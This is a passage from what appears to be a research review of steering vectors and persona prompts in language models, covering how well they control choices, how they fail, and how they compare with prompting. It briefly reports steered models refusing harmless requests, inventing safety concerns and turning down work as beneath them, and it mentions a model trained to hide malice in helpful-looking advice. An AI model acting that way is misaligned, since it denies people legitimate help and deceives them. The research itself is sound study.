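Copying at any single layer up to 24 hardly ever changed the choice. Copying at layers 28 to 34 changed it more than half the time, and at layer 35 the effect almost disappeared. Plausibly, the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens in the earlier layers, gathers the result at the closing token, and has finished reading it by layer 35. If so, steering the task tokens at layer 23 would change the evaluation before the model chooses.

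The closing token seems to hold both the position of the preferred task and its identity. In a follow-up on 200 prompts, copying the token's activations at all layers from one run to another reversed about 84% of choices when both runs had the same tasks. Renaming the options from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered this only to 75%. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%, presumably because only the position information still applied.

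### Value or obedience

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector is an evaluative representation, meaning it represents how favourable a task is to the model in its current context. They conclude this because the vector predicts preferences, tracks them when they change, and affects choices when added. But the vector might instead track obedience to the persona prompt. A task would then score highly because the character is supposed to pick it, whether or not anything in the model favours it.

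The results in open-ended text partly fit this rival reading. Under the Kross prompt, adding the vector raised a judge model's average rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions that invited self-reflection. Without a persona prompt, the rating stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale. The contrarian persona also seemed to become more contrarian, though the only evidence for that is sample responses. The vector therefore makes the active persona more pronounced instead of adding a fixed trait.

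One example shows why this is ambiguous. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play Kross and spoke of empathy and growth. With the vector added, it answered in character and praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". The steered model was more like Kross, but it was also following its instructions better.

The researchers reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona prompt. This is evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the vector just makes the model follow the prompt more closely. But the vector might instead mark a task as the one the prompt asks for. Adding it to an unsuitable task would then make the model treat that task as suitable, and the model might choose it because it is still following the prompt.

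The default persona provides stronger evidence because there is no persona prompt to obey. The vector still predicts and controls choices there, and it changes the model's attitude in open-ended text. Subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Adding it strongly made the model rate its willingness at 12 out of 10, state preferences of its own and turn down some work as beneath it. Greater obedience would not explain why the model turned down work. The vector also affects how the model handles harmful requests and whether it points out ethical problems.

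A cleaner test would separate liking from instructions within one prompt, for example by telling the model that it hates cheese but must choose the task about cheese. If the vector tracks value, the task's score should stay low even when the model picks it, but if the vector tracks obedience, the score should rise.

A commenter on the earlier report also suggested that the vector might represent what is likely to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe scores each task separately, so it can't be detecting which of two options the model is about to write about. This is a good reply for pairwise choices, but the probe might still be detecting whether the model is likely to carry out a task or refuse it.

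### Value without feeling

Even if the vector represents value, it need not represent anything like pleasure. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines three other studies and argues that their tests do not separate states that function like pleasure or displeasure from preferences, value judgments and role-play. The same caution applies to this vector. The earlier report uses the term "evaluative" rather than "valence", which refers to how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, because "valence" brings in further assumptions.

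*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* gives an experimental reason to distinguish between the two. The researchers built a vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states and added it while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". They then stopped steering and asked the model to choose a zone. Even with identical text, positive steering made five of seven models favour the steered zone. The effect was not robust in Gemma-3-27B, the model whose choices the preference vector controls so well. The experiments differ too much to show that the two vectors capture different things, but steering that works with one may not work with the other.

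The effect on the zones was about as large when the text described somebody else's visit. It also carried over to predictions about a person who had never visited either zone. The models thus seem to have stored the value as a property of the zone that applies to anyone who might choose it. The preference vector could similarly mark a task as attractive to anyone in the situation, not just to the character who is choosing. A researcher could test this by steering a task while the model plays Kross and asking which task the mathematician would pick.

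### How far the result extends

Steering has shown this control over choices only in Gemma-3-27B. In the Qwen-3.5-122B pilot, the probe at the steering layer was more accurate than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946 compared with 0.874. But at the best of six layers, steering moved Qwen's choices by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering barely increased the effect. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but not one as large as Gemma's.

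One possible reason is that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single vector works less well on such models. Another possible reason is that larger models have room to keep the preferences of different personas separate.

The researchers also trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of only prompting it. The default probe's predictions then correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist probe's predictions correlated with the default preferences at 0.05. In Qwen, the overlap may therefore depend on the persona coming from a prompt, though the test covers only one way of training a persona. A probe from Llama 3.1 8B did transfer to versions of that model trained to have particular characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, so training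 a persona into the weights does not always remove the overlap.

Even Gemma does not need the vector to choose. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the activations, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. They suggest that this is because the model spreads the computation over many directions. Removing a random direction changed more choices, and in some cases as few as 75% stayed the same. This is puzzling because a random direction usually accounts for very little of the activations, so removing it should have almost no effect. Until someone explains that result, the removal test is hard to interpret. Removing several related directions together would be a better test of whether the model relies on them.

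## When steering vectors fail

When Gilg and colleagues tried to steer Qwen-3.5-122B, the model's choices barely changed. Other failures are harder to notice. A steering vector can shift the average answer in the intended direction while pushing many individual answers the wrong way. It can also work only on the kind of prompt used to derive it, or change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the preference it is named after.

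Some of the most systematic evidence comes from *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, in which Subbiah, Hall and McKeown built vectors for 36 preferences a user might have about writing style, such as wanting bullet points, sarcasm or rhyme, and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These aren't the model's own preferences, and a style that resists steering doesn't imply that a choice would, because a model has to keep up a rhyme over many lines but can choose option A with a single token. However, the vectors were built and added in the usual way, so if one fails on a new task or clashes with another, the method itself may be at fault, and vectors for choices could have the same problems.

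### No effect

When steering fails in this way, the steered score stays close to the unsteered score at every steering strength that leaves the model coherent.

One possible cause of failure is that the behaviour is poorly suited to a fixed vector. In both models that Subbiah and colleagues tested, the ten best-expressed styles included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. The bottom ten in both included tweets, screenplays, rhyme, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure and conditional expressions. The successful styles affect a text as a whole, while rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, and a vector added equally at every token can't target only those places. However, the ranking uses the final score, not the gain over the unsteered model, so bullet points and formal tone may rank high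 partly because chatbots often use them anyway.

A steering vector also adds little when the model already shows the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using a judge model to score each from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 by default and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering produced the largest gains on traits that the default behaviour excludes. Hyperbole was among the five most steerable traits in both models, alongside impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

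The default behaviour also matched an expert's standards. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results picked seven of 17 traits as desirable in a therapist. Those seven included all six therapist traits that both models showed by default.

The scale explains part of this pattern, because a trait that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so they didn't test whether subtracting one would suppress a default trait. In a choice experiment, researchers can account for this ceiling by measuring the model's default preference first, then steering against it or using pairs on which the model is undecided.

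*PERSONA* (2026) reports the same ceiling for traits that training favours. It also reports resistance from traits that safety training suppresses, which can prevent researchers from building the vector. When prompted to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the responses needed for the contrast, so Zeng and colleagues built the vector on a less restricted version of the model and added it to the original. The original's average score for evil reached 62, although individual responses varied widely, and the remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning. A failed attempt to build a vector therefore doesn't show that the model has no direction for the trait.

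### The opposite effect on some prompts

Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 1.5 on two thirds of prompts and lowers them by 0.6 on the rest. The average log-odds rise by 0.8, which looks like success. A researcher has to measure the shift on each prompt separately to find the prompts where the vector had the opposite effect.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, the vector shifted the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour being steered. A vector might work better when the intended answer was labelled B rather than A, or was "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when building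 it. Reporting the shift separately for each label would catch this. Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would help, using 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. A prompt for building the vector could end with the answer filled in, begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or include five worked examples. They tested each feature alone and in every combination, which made seven types of prompt.

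All seven types produced vectors that worked in the right direction on average, and none was clearly best. With every type, the vectors lowered the log-odds of the intended answer on a large share of the questions, about a third overall and between 3% and 50% depending on the question set. These figures count any drop, however small, and a drop need not change the answer, so steering did not necessarily reverse a third of the choices.

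Braun and colleagues found two measures that predict how well a vector will steer. One is how closely the differences between matched texts agree in direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Suppose two pairs of texts give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, the steering vector, is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) give the same steering vector, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.6, so it describes the individual examples much less well.

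The other measure is how cleanly the vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The researchers projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ is the average position of each group on the line and σ its spread. If the averages are 2 apart and both spreads are 0.5, d′ is 4, and for bell-shaped groups only about 2% of the examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If both spreads are 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. Question sets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

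A researcher can compute both measures before steering anything, but it is unclear how widely they apply. The evidence for them comes from one model and one kind of question, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the distance between the two sets of activations did not usefully predict success. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends the work, Braun (2025) argues that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of the model's representation of a behaviour. Poorly chosen examples could also produce scattered differences, so a low score may be a reason to improve the examples before giving up on the behaviour.

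### Loss of coherence

Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each vector that expressed the style most while keeping the text's average coherence at 75 or above, as rated by a judge model from 0 to 100. Earlier work generally used a threshold of 50. Some vectors still produced incoherent text, mostly in Qwen, and others barely expressed the style, mostly in Llama. Both problems can occur when a vector is a poor match for a style, because it has no effect when weak and makes the text incoherent when strengthened.

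Tuning used only five questions per setting, so some vectors may have passed the coherence check by luck. It would be safer to rate coherence again at the final strength, on the prompts used for the main test.

In a choice experiment, an effect that rises with steering strength and then falls is a warning sign. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards various human values, and the model picked the matching answer most often at strengths of about 15 to 20 and less often beyond that. Qwen also gave more when Sun and Zhang subtracted their altruism vector too strongly, which may be another case. A researcher who tests only one strength can't tell whether it is above or below the peak.

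### No transfer to a new task

A vector can work well on prompts like those used to build it and fail on others. Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to get better at public speaking, and then used them while the models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. They suggest that an added style may be less natural in summaries because summaries are usually impersonal. In both models, second-person narration and the use of headers transferred badly, while the tweet style became much stronger.

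Some of the change may come from how it was measured, because a different judge model rated the summaries and emails, on a scale from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 100. Using the same judge and scale for both tasks would show how much of the loss is real.

Tan and colleagues made a smaller change by building vectors with plain prompts and testing them on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well without the instruction usually still worked with it, but on average less strongly. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instruction. This limits their usefulness, because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they would not otherwise show.

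Steering vectors for choices have sometimes transferred well to new settings. Zhang and colleagues' altruism vectors worked in games that weren't used to build them, and the preference vector from Gemma's default choices worked under six persona prompts. But in both cases the model was still making much the same kind of choice. A harder test for the preference vector would be whether applying it to a task's description changes how much effort the model puts into the task.

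### Interference between vectors

Steering can fail when a user wants to shift two preferences at once. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of combining two style vectors, and every one lowered the average expression of the styles, by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using each vector alone. Some methods kept each vector near its tuned strength, either by adding the two at different layers or by first removing the part of one that overlapped with the other. These often made the text incoherent, with average coherence between 37 and 56. Scaling the vectors to the same length and averaging them kept coherence between 76 and 97, but one style often dominated.

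The researchers then combined up to four vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. The requested styles became weaker with each added vector, and with four vectors most methods no longer produced them. Dilution explains part of this for the method that averages vectors of equal length. Each of *n* vectors contributes only 1/*n* of the average, so going from two vectors to four halves every contribution. Coherence rose as the researchers added vectors this way, which also suggests that the total push was getting weaker. They note that the strength probably needs to increase with the number of vectors.

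Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at full strength and comparing each trait's score with the best it had reached alone. In 64 pairs neither trait lost more than 20 points, in 67 only one did, and in 40 both did. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait by default.

A model can show a default trait without that trait's vector, which may explain much of this difference. Two full-strength vectors also disturb the activations more than one does, so a pair can fail even if the traits don't conflict. To test whether a conflict is the cause, a researcher could replace one vector with a random vector of the same length. If the remaining trait weakens just as much, the cause is the size of the disturbance, not a conflict between the traits.

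### The right effect for the wrong reason

A vector can pass all these checks and still not control the preference it is named after. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tested for this by comparing each vector with one built the same way for a rival target. The two targets were Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector came from the difference between an instruction to apply one framework and a neutral instruction. A judge model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

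Instructions in the prompt separated the ethical frameworks much more clearly than steering vectors did. A framework's score was 0.74 to 0.98 higher when the model was instructed to use it than when it was instructed to use its rival. With vectors, the corresponding difference in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters was at most about 0.05, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. At the higher of two steering strengths, the models gave word-for-word identical answers with the Kantian and utilitarian vectors in 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model.

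The reason becomes clear if we write the two vectors as

*v*K = *s* + *d* and *v*U = *s* − *d*

where *s* is what they share and *d* is what separates them. The separating part made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the effect of a general instruction to apply some ethical framework, so both vectors mostly carried that request. Subtracting one vector from the other removes *s*. Steering along *d* alone, at higher strengths, recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the separation that prompting achieved without much loss of quality.

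Vectors that Xu and Sun built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less, and at a high enough strength they moved the tone in opposite directions. The ethics scores also measure only the reasoning in the answers, so they don't show how the vectors would affect an A-or-B choice. But a similar comparison would work for task preferences. Someone who builds a "loves mathematics" vector by contrast with neutral text should build a "loves fiction" vector too. If both make the model choose mathematics equally often, neither captures a preference for a subject.

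A theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides. Abootorabi and colleagues built vectors for 20 values and compared the cosine similarities between the vectors with those the circle predicts, which are cos(*k* · 18°) for values *k* steps apart. They tested four methods based on differences between activations and three that train a vector directly to produce the desired answers.

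| Model | Method | Correlation with the circle | Gain in matching answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Activation differences | 0.27 to 0.51 | 9.4 to 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Direct training | 0.03 to 0.12 | 5.5 to 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation differences | 0.31 to 0.50 | 6.6 to 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct training | −0.05 to 0.11 | 6.0 to 7.5 |

Both models in the table are base versions. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the correlations for the activation-difference methods fell to between 0.20 and 0.33.

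Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that directly trained vectors may rely on shortcuts that produce the right answers without representing the value. They describe the gains as comparable, but on Llama three of the four activation-difference methods gained more than twice as much as any directly trained vector. This matters because weak vectors may match the circle badly just because they are noisy. One comparison avoids this objection, since the weakest activation-difference method on Llama gained 6.6 points, less than the best directly trained vector, but correlated better with the circle (0.31 compared with −0.04).

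The circle describes people's values, and a model could have stable values arranged differently, so a poor match doesn't prove that a vector uses a shortcut. Steering towards one value and measuring the others is more informative. Vectors from activation differences also tended to move the model towards neighbouring values and away from opposing ones, while the side effects of the directly trained vectors showed almost no such pattern. Anyone who steers a model towards one preference can run a similar check by measuring its choices on related and opposed options.

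### Many vectors for one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors would produce the same steering results, so those results cannot support the claim that a vector is the model's representation of the preference it controls.

In the invented generosity example, adding the vector (3, 1) raises the log-odds of sharing by 2, because the later layers subtract the second activation from the first. Adding (2, 0) or (12, 10) also raises them by 2. These vectors differ from (3, 1) only by multiples of (1, 1), which change both activations equally, so the subtraction cancels the difference.

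Venkatesh and Kurapath generalise this to the scores that a model gives every possible next token. For small steering strengths, the scores after steering are approximately

*o*(*h* + *αv*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + *α* · *Jv*

where *J* is a matrix that records how much each score changes when each activation changes slightly. Suppose there is a direction *u* that has no effect on the scores, so that *Ju* = 0. Then

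*J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv* + *Ju* = *Jv*

and *v* + *u* steers exactly as *v* does. Any multiple of *u* works too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The theorem assumes that the model is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect. It applies to a researcher who can read and edit one layer and places no other requirements on the vector. It also requires a direction *u* that has no effect, which is the hardest condition to establish. A model has many more possible tokens than activations in a layer, so nothing guarantees that some direction leaves every score unchanged. *J* also differs between prompts, so the same *u* would have to work for all of them. The researchers offer evidence that activations vary along few directions, but acknowledge they didn't show that the later layers ignore the rest.

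Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, such as formality, and then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Average trait scores changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The outputs were therefore quite different, though they showed about the same amount of the trait.

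A pairwise choice depends on a single number, the log-odds between two options. The 150 pairs used to steer Gemma, each in two orders, give 300 log-odds, while the preference vector has 5,376 components. In the linear approximation, more than 5,000 independent directions could therefore be added to the vector without changing any of the measured log-odds. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that vectors from seven types of prompt steered about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

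This limits what we can conclude from successful steering, though steering remains just as useful for changing choices. An experiment can establish that adding a vector makes the model choose mathematics more often, but it takes more evidence to show that the vector is the model's liking for mathematics. There is some such evidence for Gilg and colleagues' vector, because it also predicts the scores of new tasks and follows changes in the prompt. Adding a direction that has no effect on choices to the vector could still spoil those predictions, so the two kinds of evidence together rule out vectors that steering alone would allow, although they don't single out one vector.

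## Comparing the three methods on one scale

In log-odds, telling Claude Mythos Preview that a question came from Anthropic's model welfare team shifted its choices by about 1.2, the long safety monitor persona raised refusals by about 0.76, and the preference vector moved Gemma-3-27B's choices by 9.2. These figures don't measure how much stronger one method is than another, because they come from different models making different choices. The 9.2 also runs from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push towards it, while the other two figures compare an intervention with its absence. Measured from the unsteered choice, the vector's shift is about 4.6. Gilg and colleagues had also searched for the best layer, whereas nobody had tried to make the sentence about the welfare team as persuasive as possible.

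*What Can We Actually Steer?* compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same 50 behaviours, but its prompting baseline used GPT-4 and its steering experiments used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A difference between the prompting and steering results could therefore come from the method or from the model.

Sentences of persona also can't be converted into units of steering strength. A persona prompt has no natural unit of strength, and adding sentences can weaken a trait as well as strengthen it. Steering strength is a number, but its meaning depends on the vector, the layer and the model. It also depends on the decision, as Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. Researchers therefore have to compare the methods by their effects on choices, not by how much of each they applied.

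### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use one model and one set of choices, and measure each method's log-odds shift from the same baseline. It would also compare the methods at the same level of coherence, because almost any vector looks powerful if we ignore how much it damages the text. For example, *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how coherent a model's answers were under a prompt, adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were equally coherent, and then compared how much of the target trait each method produced.

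A fair comparison also requires tuning each method. It is easy to neglect this for prompts, since any sentence that mentions the trait seems good enough. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed template with prompts that a language model had written for each concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the template raised the concept score by 0.77 points out of 2 and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.30. The tailored prompts raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11. A study that used only the template would have underestimated prompting.

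For steering, Chen and colleagues describe a way to choose the strength that uses log-odds directly. They measure *g*, the rise in log-odds per unit of strength near zero, and set

strength = (target log-odds − current log-odds) / *g*

Suppose a model picks the safer of two investments 30% of the time, a log-odds of −0.85, and the researcher wants 50%, a log-odds of 0. If *g* is 0.017, the strength should be about 0.85 / 0.017 = 50. The formula assumes that log-odds change linearly with strength, so the researcher still has to report the actual probability at that strength.

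No published study appears to have tested context framings, persona prompts and steering vectors together under these conditions. The closest studies use two of the three. Gilg and colleagues steered the same task choices under different persona prompts, and Chen and colleagues compared an instruction with a steering vector on a single investment choice. The most complete theory of how two methods combine covers worked examples and steering.

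### Context as evidence, steering as a change of prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat both methods as ways of changing what a model believes about the answers it should give. Let *c* be the hypothesis that it should answer like someone with a certain trait, such as an interest in science, and *c′* the hypothesis that it should not. By Bayes' rule, once the model has read a context *x*, the odds between the two are

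P(*c*|*x*) / P(*c′*|*x*) = [P(*c*) / P(*c′*)] · [P(*x*|*c*) / P(*x*|*c′*)]

The first factor is the prior odds, which describe the model's belief before it reads the context. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better *c* predicts the context than *c′* does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

The contexts in these experiments were lists of worked examples. Each example asked whether the model would say a certain statement and gave the "yes" or "no" of a person with the trait. If every example counted equally, *N* examples would add an amount proportional to *N*. Earlier work had found that later examples add less, so suppose that the *n*th example adds *A*/*n*^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1. Summing over *N* examples then gives approximately

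*γ* · *N*^(1−*k*), where *γ* = *A* / (1 − *k*)

For steering, the theory assumes that the model reads the trait off its activations *h* with a linear formula, so that the log-odds are *w* · *h* plus a constant. Adding a steering vector *v* with strength *m* changes this to *w* · *h* + *m*(*w* · *v*) plus the same constant. The extra term doesn't depend on *h*, and therefore doesn't depend on the context either. A shift that is the same in every context has the same effect as different prior odds, which is why Bigelow and colleagues say that steering changes the prior. Writing *a* for *w* · *v*, and *b* for the log prior odds without steering, gives the full model:

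log-odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + *γ* · *N*^(1−*k*)

The formula also predicts how many examples will bring the model to an even split. With invented values of −3 for *b*, 1 for *γ* and 0.5 for *k*, the log-odds reach zero when √*N* is 3, which takes nine examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds reduces this to four examples, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to sixteen.

The researchers fitted the four constants to the average answers of Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths, and then predicted the answers at strengths they had left out. The correlation between the predicted and real answers was 0.98, averaged over five personas that the model rarely matches by default. It was nearly the same for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For traits that the model is more likely to show anyway, such as an interest in science or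 music or a desire to create allies, the correlation was 0.87. Answers that start high have less room to change, which may explain part of the drop.

A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for a formula with four constants, but it doesn't prove that the effects add exactly. The strengths left out of the fitting were mostly between strengths that were included, and a formula with a small interaction between context and steering might fit about as well. The fit also doesn't show that the language model literally holds prior beliefs. A framing could raise the log-odds by changing what the model prefers or only its guess about what the asker wants, and the fit can't distinguish the two.

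### Why combined effects mislead in percentages

Suppose a model picks an option 5% of the time, and a sentence of context shifts its log-odds by 2. The option's share rises to 28%, a gain of 23 percentage points. A steering vector that also shifts the log-odds by 2 has the same effect on its own. If the two shifts add when the methods are combined, the total shift of 4 raises the share to 74%, whereas adding the percentage-point gains would give 51%.

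A researcher who found 74% might report that context and steering reinforce each other, even though each shifted the log-odds by the same amount as it does alone. The opposite mistake is possible if the model starts at 50%. One log-odds shift of 2 then raises the probability to 88% and a second raises it only to 98%, which could look like interference. To show that two methods help or hinder each other, researchers therefore need to compare the combined log-odds shift with the sum of the separate shifts.

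The sum only works within limits. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, answers drifted towards 50% at large steering strengths, however many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The only kind of context they tested was worked examples, so treating a persona sentence as one more piece of evidence is an extrapolation. The formula can describe a request that backfires by giving it a negative log Bayes factor, but it can't predict which requests will backfire.

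Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, report a case where steering did not seem to add to the effect of a persona prompt. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and used the scores to find a direction for extraversion. The model then had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half typical of extraverts and half of introverts. Steering alone could move its choices from one half to the other. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength that left the text coherent.

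Frising and Balcells take this as a sign that explicit descriptions dominate steering, but that can't be true in general, because the preference vector controlled Gemma's choices under six persona prompts. The result might still fit the formula. If the description put the log-odds of an extraverted statement at 8, steering that subtracted 4 would still leave a probability of 98%, and the list of chosen statements would look the same. The probabilities behind the choices would show whether steering had no effect or just too small an effect to change the selection. Frising and Balcells also steered only the last token of the prompt, while Gilg and colleagues steered the tokens that described the options.

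### Prompts and vectors on the same choice

Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to directly comparing methods on a preference. They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US Treasuries, which are safer but return less. They either told the model to be more risk-averse by a set percentage (10%, 20%, 30% and so on) or left the prompt unchanged and strengthened a sparse autoencoder feature associated with avoidance and caution.

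The feature and the instruction both made the model more likely to choose Treasuries. The feature's effect grew gradually, while the instruction produced sudden jumps, even when the researchers raised the percentage one point at a time. The instructions also produced jumps in GPT-5.5, so the jumps are not limited to small models.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. Chen and colleagues used the log-odds formula to choose steering strengths that would raise the targeted probability in even steps, but they had no such calibration for the instruction. "20% more risk-averse" also has no agreed meaning, for a model or a person. Changing the number of worked examples might be a better way to adjust a prompt's effect, since it changed the answers fairly predictably in experiments by Bigelow and colleagues. But a steering strength can take any value, and one calibrated on the original question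 worked almost unchanged on two rewordings of it.

The stronger argument for the vector comes from questions where risk should make no difference. In one, the model chose between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million. With the vector, it picked the $12 million project at every steering strength tested, but a strong enough instruction to be risk-averse made it switch to the $7 million one. A similar instruction could also make it answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices fall as interest rates rise.

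Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to "concept leakage". When they told the model to be 100% more risk-averse, features for other topics also changed, by up to about half as much as the feature for risk aversion. This measure almost automatically favours the vector, because the vector is itself one of the features being counted. The choice between the two projects is better evidence because it tests the model's behaviour, but it is only one choice, and a model might reasonably treat a very insistent instruction as a hint to take the more modest option.

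### Control and damage in longer text

Choosing one of two investments takes a single token, so it reveals little about coherence. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared the methods on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment, topic or readability. For prompting, they asked the model for more or less of the same property.

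Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models. Llama 1B's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 by default, where 0 is neutral. Prompting for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting was better at making the language more complex. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective, partly because prompting improved more with model size.

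Steering gave more control than prompting, but at strengths above 2 the summaries became repetitive and included invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article. Prompting hardly affected quality. Steering reduced quality less in larger models, but at high strengths it made every model's summaries worse.

Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance of control and quality. To shift sentiment by half a point, Gemma 12B needed a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same shift. The lower strength did less damage to the text. At high strengths, however, the combination did more damage than steering alone. This is roughly what would happen if the effects of the prompt and the vector added together. The prompt would supply part of the shift, so the vector could be weak enough to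 keep the text coherent.

### From AxBench to newer steering methods

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made prompting the standard to beat. It covers 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steered model answers ordinary requests, and a judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the final score zero. For steering, Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the best strength for each concept and reported results on the other half.

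Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, a vector trained both to detect the concept and to produce it, averaged 0.543. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the trained vector's score fell slightly.

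Better feature selection has since closed part of the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the features of a sparse autoencoder, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. That is a large improvement, but LoRA averaged only 0.615, well below prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte started by asking what a prompt does to the activations. They had a model write an answer with a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without that prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere, so it is a poor imitation. They replaced it with

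*h′* = *h* + *α* · *λ*(*h*) · *v*

where *λ*(*h*) is a small learned formula that decides from the activations how hard to push at each token, and is never negative. They trained this formula and the vector together to reproduce the activations that successful prompts cause.

When applied at every layer, the method outscored prompting on both AxBench models, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became less relevant. On personality traits, with coherence matched to that of the prompted answers, the method scored 83.9 out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting and 34.8 for an ordinary difference-of-means vector. In two Llama models, it beat prompting by only about one point.

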